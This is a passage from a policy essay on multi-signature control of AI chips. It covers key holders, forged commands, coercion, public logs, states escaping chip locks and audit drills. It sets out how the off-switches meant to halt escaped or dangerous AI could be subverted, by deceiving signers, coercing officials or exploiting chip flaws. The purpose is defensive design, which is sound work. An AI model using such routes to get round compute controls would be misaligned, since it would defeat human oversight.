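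A chip command could be even harder to read. The sample command shown earlier identifies 40,000 chips by a fingerprint, which would appear on a screen as 64 letters and digits. An official could not tell from these which data centre the command would slow down. The device would have to compare the attached list with a register of chips and display a plain sentence: "Slow all 40,000 chips at this site to 20% until 17 March." Each holder needs its own independent copy of the register, because an office that supplied all seven copies could put the wrong site's name beside the chip numbers.

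Not every holder has to check this carefully for the protection to work. Syed and colleagues require that every group able to sign include at least one honest member who checks independently. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three such holders are enough, because the other four cannot reach five signatures alone. Under the 3-of-7 rule suggested earlier for short licences, five such holders would be needed.

Syed and colleagues also separate ordinary payments from changes to who controls the wallet. A key holder could do the same with two devices kept in different safes, one that signs only licences and one that signs only membership changes. If the licence device's screen showed false information, the key holder could then be tricked into signing, at worst, an unwanted licence.

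None of this protects officials against a false reason for a genuine command. A forged intelligence report that a model has escaped could lead them to approve stopping the wrong data centre, even if the screen describes the order correctly.

### Servers that sign whatever they receive

When signing is automatic, no person reads a request before it is signed. On 30 October 2026, Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the damage from a theft at the exchange at around $6.3 billion. Binance's initial investigation suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals, and it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. The FBI blamed North Korea, and ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the thieves took the money within minutes.

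The licence servers proposed earlier could have the same weakness. Someone who could edit enough of their lists of approved data centres could obtain genuine licences for a forbidden project without removing any keys from their vaults.

With the Binance theft in mind, Syed and colleagues add a spending limit that a separate system enforces, though they do not claim it would have prevented that theft. In their tests, a program with a budget of 100 units never exceeded it, even in 20 trials with 64 simultaneous requests each. When they compromised the source of customers' instructions, bad requests got through, but the budget still capped total spending.

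A licence server could likewise refuse to add more than 1,000 chips a day without a second official's approval. This cap would only delay an attacker, who could still add 10,000 chips in ten days, the scale of unauthorized use that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent, so somebody has to review the additions at least weekly.

### Threats and court orders

An official may understand a command and still sign it because a kidnapper or a judge forces them to. Kidnapping and court orders need different remedies.

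Some alarm systems accept a second code that appears to switch them off but silently calls for help. A signing device could have a similar duress code, but it would have to produce a real signature while secretly warning the other holders, because the kidnapper could detect a fake one within seconds. If that signature was the fifth, the warning would come too late to prevent the command, and the other holders could only try to reverse it.

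A time lock is a stronger safeguard where speed does not matter. If a device waited 48 hours before signing any change to the rules or members, no matter who was present, a kidnapper would have to hold the official for two days without anyone noticing. The same delay would make stop commands useless in an emergency, so they need another safeguard, such as requiring two officials in different cities to unlock the key, although this makes the key more likely to be unavailable.

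Duress codes offer little protection against coercion by a key holder's own government, which may have bought the device and written its instructions. An official who used the code might be committing a crime. Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop once they receive one. A key holder could try this, but a government might order it to keep publishing.

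When an official is forced to refuse to sign, it is even harder to detect than when one is forced to sign. To the other holders, an official who has been forbidden to sign looks the same as one who is ill or has a broken device. Multichain took about seven weeks after its chief executive's arrest to tell its users why it was in trouble.

The best protection against legal orders is the limit on keys per government suggested earlier. In the fictional scheme, three keys would let a government stop the chips and two would let it block a change of members, so the safe limit is one. The government of a large economy could still apply indirect pressure, for example by threatening a foreign auditing firm with the loss of its bank accounts, and the firm's own government might be unable to help.

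### A public record of commands

A cheating key holder, or someone coercing key holders, benefits from issuing commands in secret. Secret commands are harder to issue if each chip accepts a command only with a receipt from a public log, where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one unnoticed. Web browsers use similar logs to expose false website certificates.

A log would also expose key holders who agreed to stricter rules but secretly extended the old ones for themselves. If an extension needed a receipt, their chips would reject it until it appeared in the log, where the other holders could see it.

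The audit would also have to cover the log's operator, because it could block a command by withholding its receipt. If there were three operators and a command needed receipts from any two, no single operator could hide or block a command. If a command were too sensitive to publish immediately, the log could show its fingerprint at once and the full text some weeks later, although even the fingerprint would reveal that the holders had ordered something.

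Somebody also has to read the log. The Ronin theft was on a public ledger from the moment it happened, but Sky Mavis didn't notice it for six days. Each holder should at least have software that compares every new entry with a list of the commands that holder has signed. If a command carries the holder's signature but isn't on the list, someone else has used the holder's key.

### Escape, then veto

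Aarne and Petrie describe a takeover that begins with a flaw in the chips instead of a stolen key. A state secretly removes the restrictions from a very large number of its own chips. When the other states find out, they want to loosen the rules to keep up, but the first state refuses to sign the change, so they remain bound by rules that no longer apply to it.

If new rules must be unanimous, one state can block them alone. In the fictional scheme, the government behind A and B would need a third refusal, so it would have to find an ally or coerce another party. Repairing the flaw would not restore the balance, because the state that escaped would not install the repair on its own chips.

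Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic action to prevent such a concentration of power, and that the possibility alone could keep important states from joining. In the earlier example with two rival blocs, an 11% risk of catastrophe was enough to keep a bloc in the agreement. If escaping and then blocking the others raised its chance of winning from 75% to 90%, the risk would have to be about 26% to keep it in.

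One remedy is a release command that suspends the restrictions for everybody for a fixed period, such as 30 days. Since the cheating government and one ally can withhold three signatures, the command would have to work with the remaining four. But any four states could then suspend the restrictions without evidence that anyone had escaped them, and a release would restart the race that the restrictions were supposed to prevent.

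Aarne and Petrie also consider an agreement in which chips produce evidence of what they have computed but don't enforce any rules. If one state is caught cheating, the others can abandon the limits at once because their chips don't enforce them. They think this would usually be more stable than enforced rules, since the cheater would get a shorter head start. Enforced rules would be better if breaking them for a few hours could cause a catastrophe or win the race outright, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025.

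Discovering violations and flaws earlier would reduce the damage under either kind of agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations. Rewarding researchers who report flaws would also help, but a state that had already found a flaw would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

### Police, power cuts and new factories

The signatures control only permission to compute. A data centre's host government can send in the police or cut off the electricity, and no foreign key holder can prevent it. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern them. So for any single site, the auditor should list the host government as one actor that can stop the chips.

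Since Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance when they restart, a ten-second power cut could stop computing for hours if the key holders were slow to sign or the delivery route was down. Batteries and generators protect against an accident or a saboteur at the power company, but not against a determined government, which can confiscate them.

Seizing a data centre gives a government less than seizing a power station would, because the chips still need licences to run. Any three holders can refuse those licences by taking the site off their servers' lists. The government behind A and B would need three more signatures to keep the seized chips running, though it could still sell the buildings or study the chips for flaws.

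Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing chips without the lock. They add that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments could deliberately spread production so that none ever does. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, but warns that time is running out to use this concentration to make controls practical.

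Suppose a state has a million chips in the scheme and opens a factory that makes 20,000 unlocked chips of the same speed each month. After a year, 19% of its computing power is outside the scheme, and after four years and two months, half is. The other holders could refuse licences for the million older chips in response. That threat weakens every month after the factory opens, so it matters how soon they find out. According to Ansari, monitoring the construction of new factories is already practical.

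### Drills

A paper audit depends on what people tell the auditor, whereas drills show whether the backup route exists and whether officials read their screens. Like rehearsals with the keys, drills should use commands that only test chips accept. The auditor should choose the date without telling the staff, because staff who expect a drill will already be at their desks.

| Drill | What to measure | Result that should fail the system |
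|---|---|---|
| Switch off the main delivery route | Time until licences arrive another way | Any test chip stops |
| Show a false description of a test command | Number of holders who sign | Three or more sign |
| Tell two holders not to answer | Time until the other five have signed | It exceeds the limit for that command |
| Have one officer use the duress code | Time until the other holders respond | The command could take effect first |
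| Cut the power to a test cluster | Time until it returns to full speed | Essential users could not wait that long |
| Put an unexplained command in the public log | Time until a holder questions it | Nobody asks within a day |

The limit of three in the second drill comes from the audit. A stop command takes five signatures, but the government behind A and B already has two and would need to deceive only three other holders. Any holder who signs during the drill should be retrained, even if no one else signs. If each of the seven holders had an independent 30% chance of signing a false command, an outsider would collect five signatures in about 3% of attempts. Over ten attempts, the outsider would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once.

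The auditor should set every limit before the drill, when nobody knows which result will be convenient. A scheme should fail before the drills begin if one actor can exercise any of the four powers across the whole scheme, because the quorum then does not prevent one actor from taking control. The fictional scheme fails this test because of its delivery company.

Passing a drill is weaker evidence than failing one. A scheme that passes every quarterly drill for five years has 20 successes, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Drills are good at finding a missing courier or an officer who signs without reading, but they provide almost no information about rare failures.

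After a failed drill, the key holders should not add more chips to the scheme until they have fixed the cause and passed the same drill on another date with different officers on duty. They should also repeat the paper audit whenever a holder changes its supplier, its landlord or the person who provides holiday cover.
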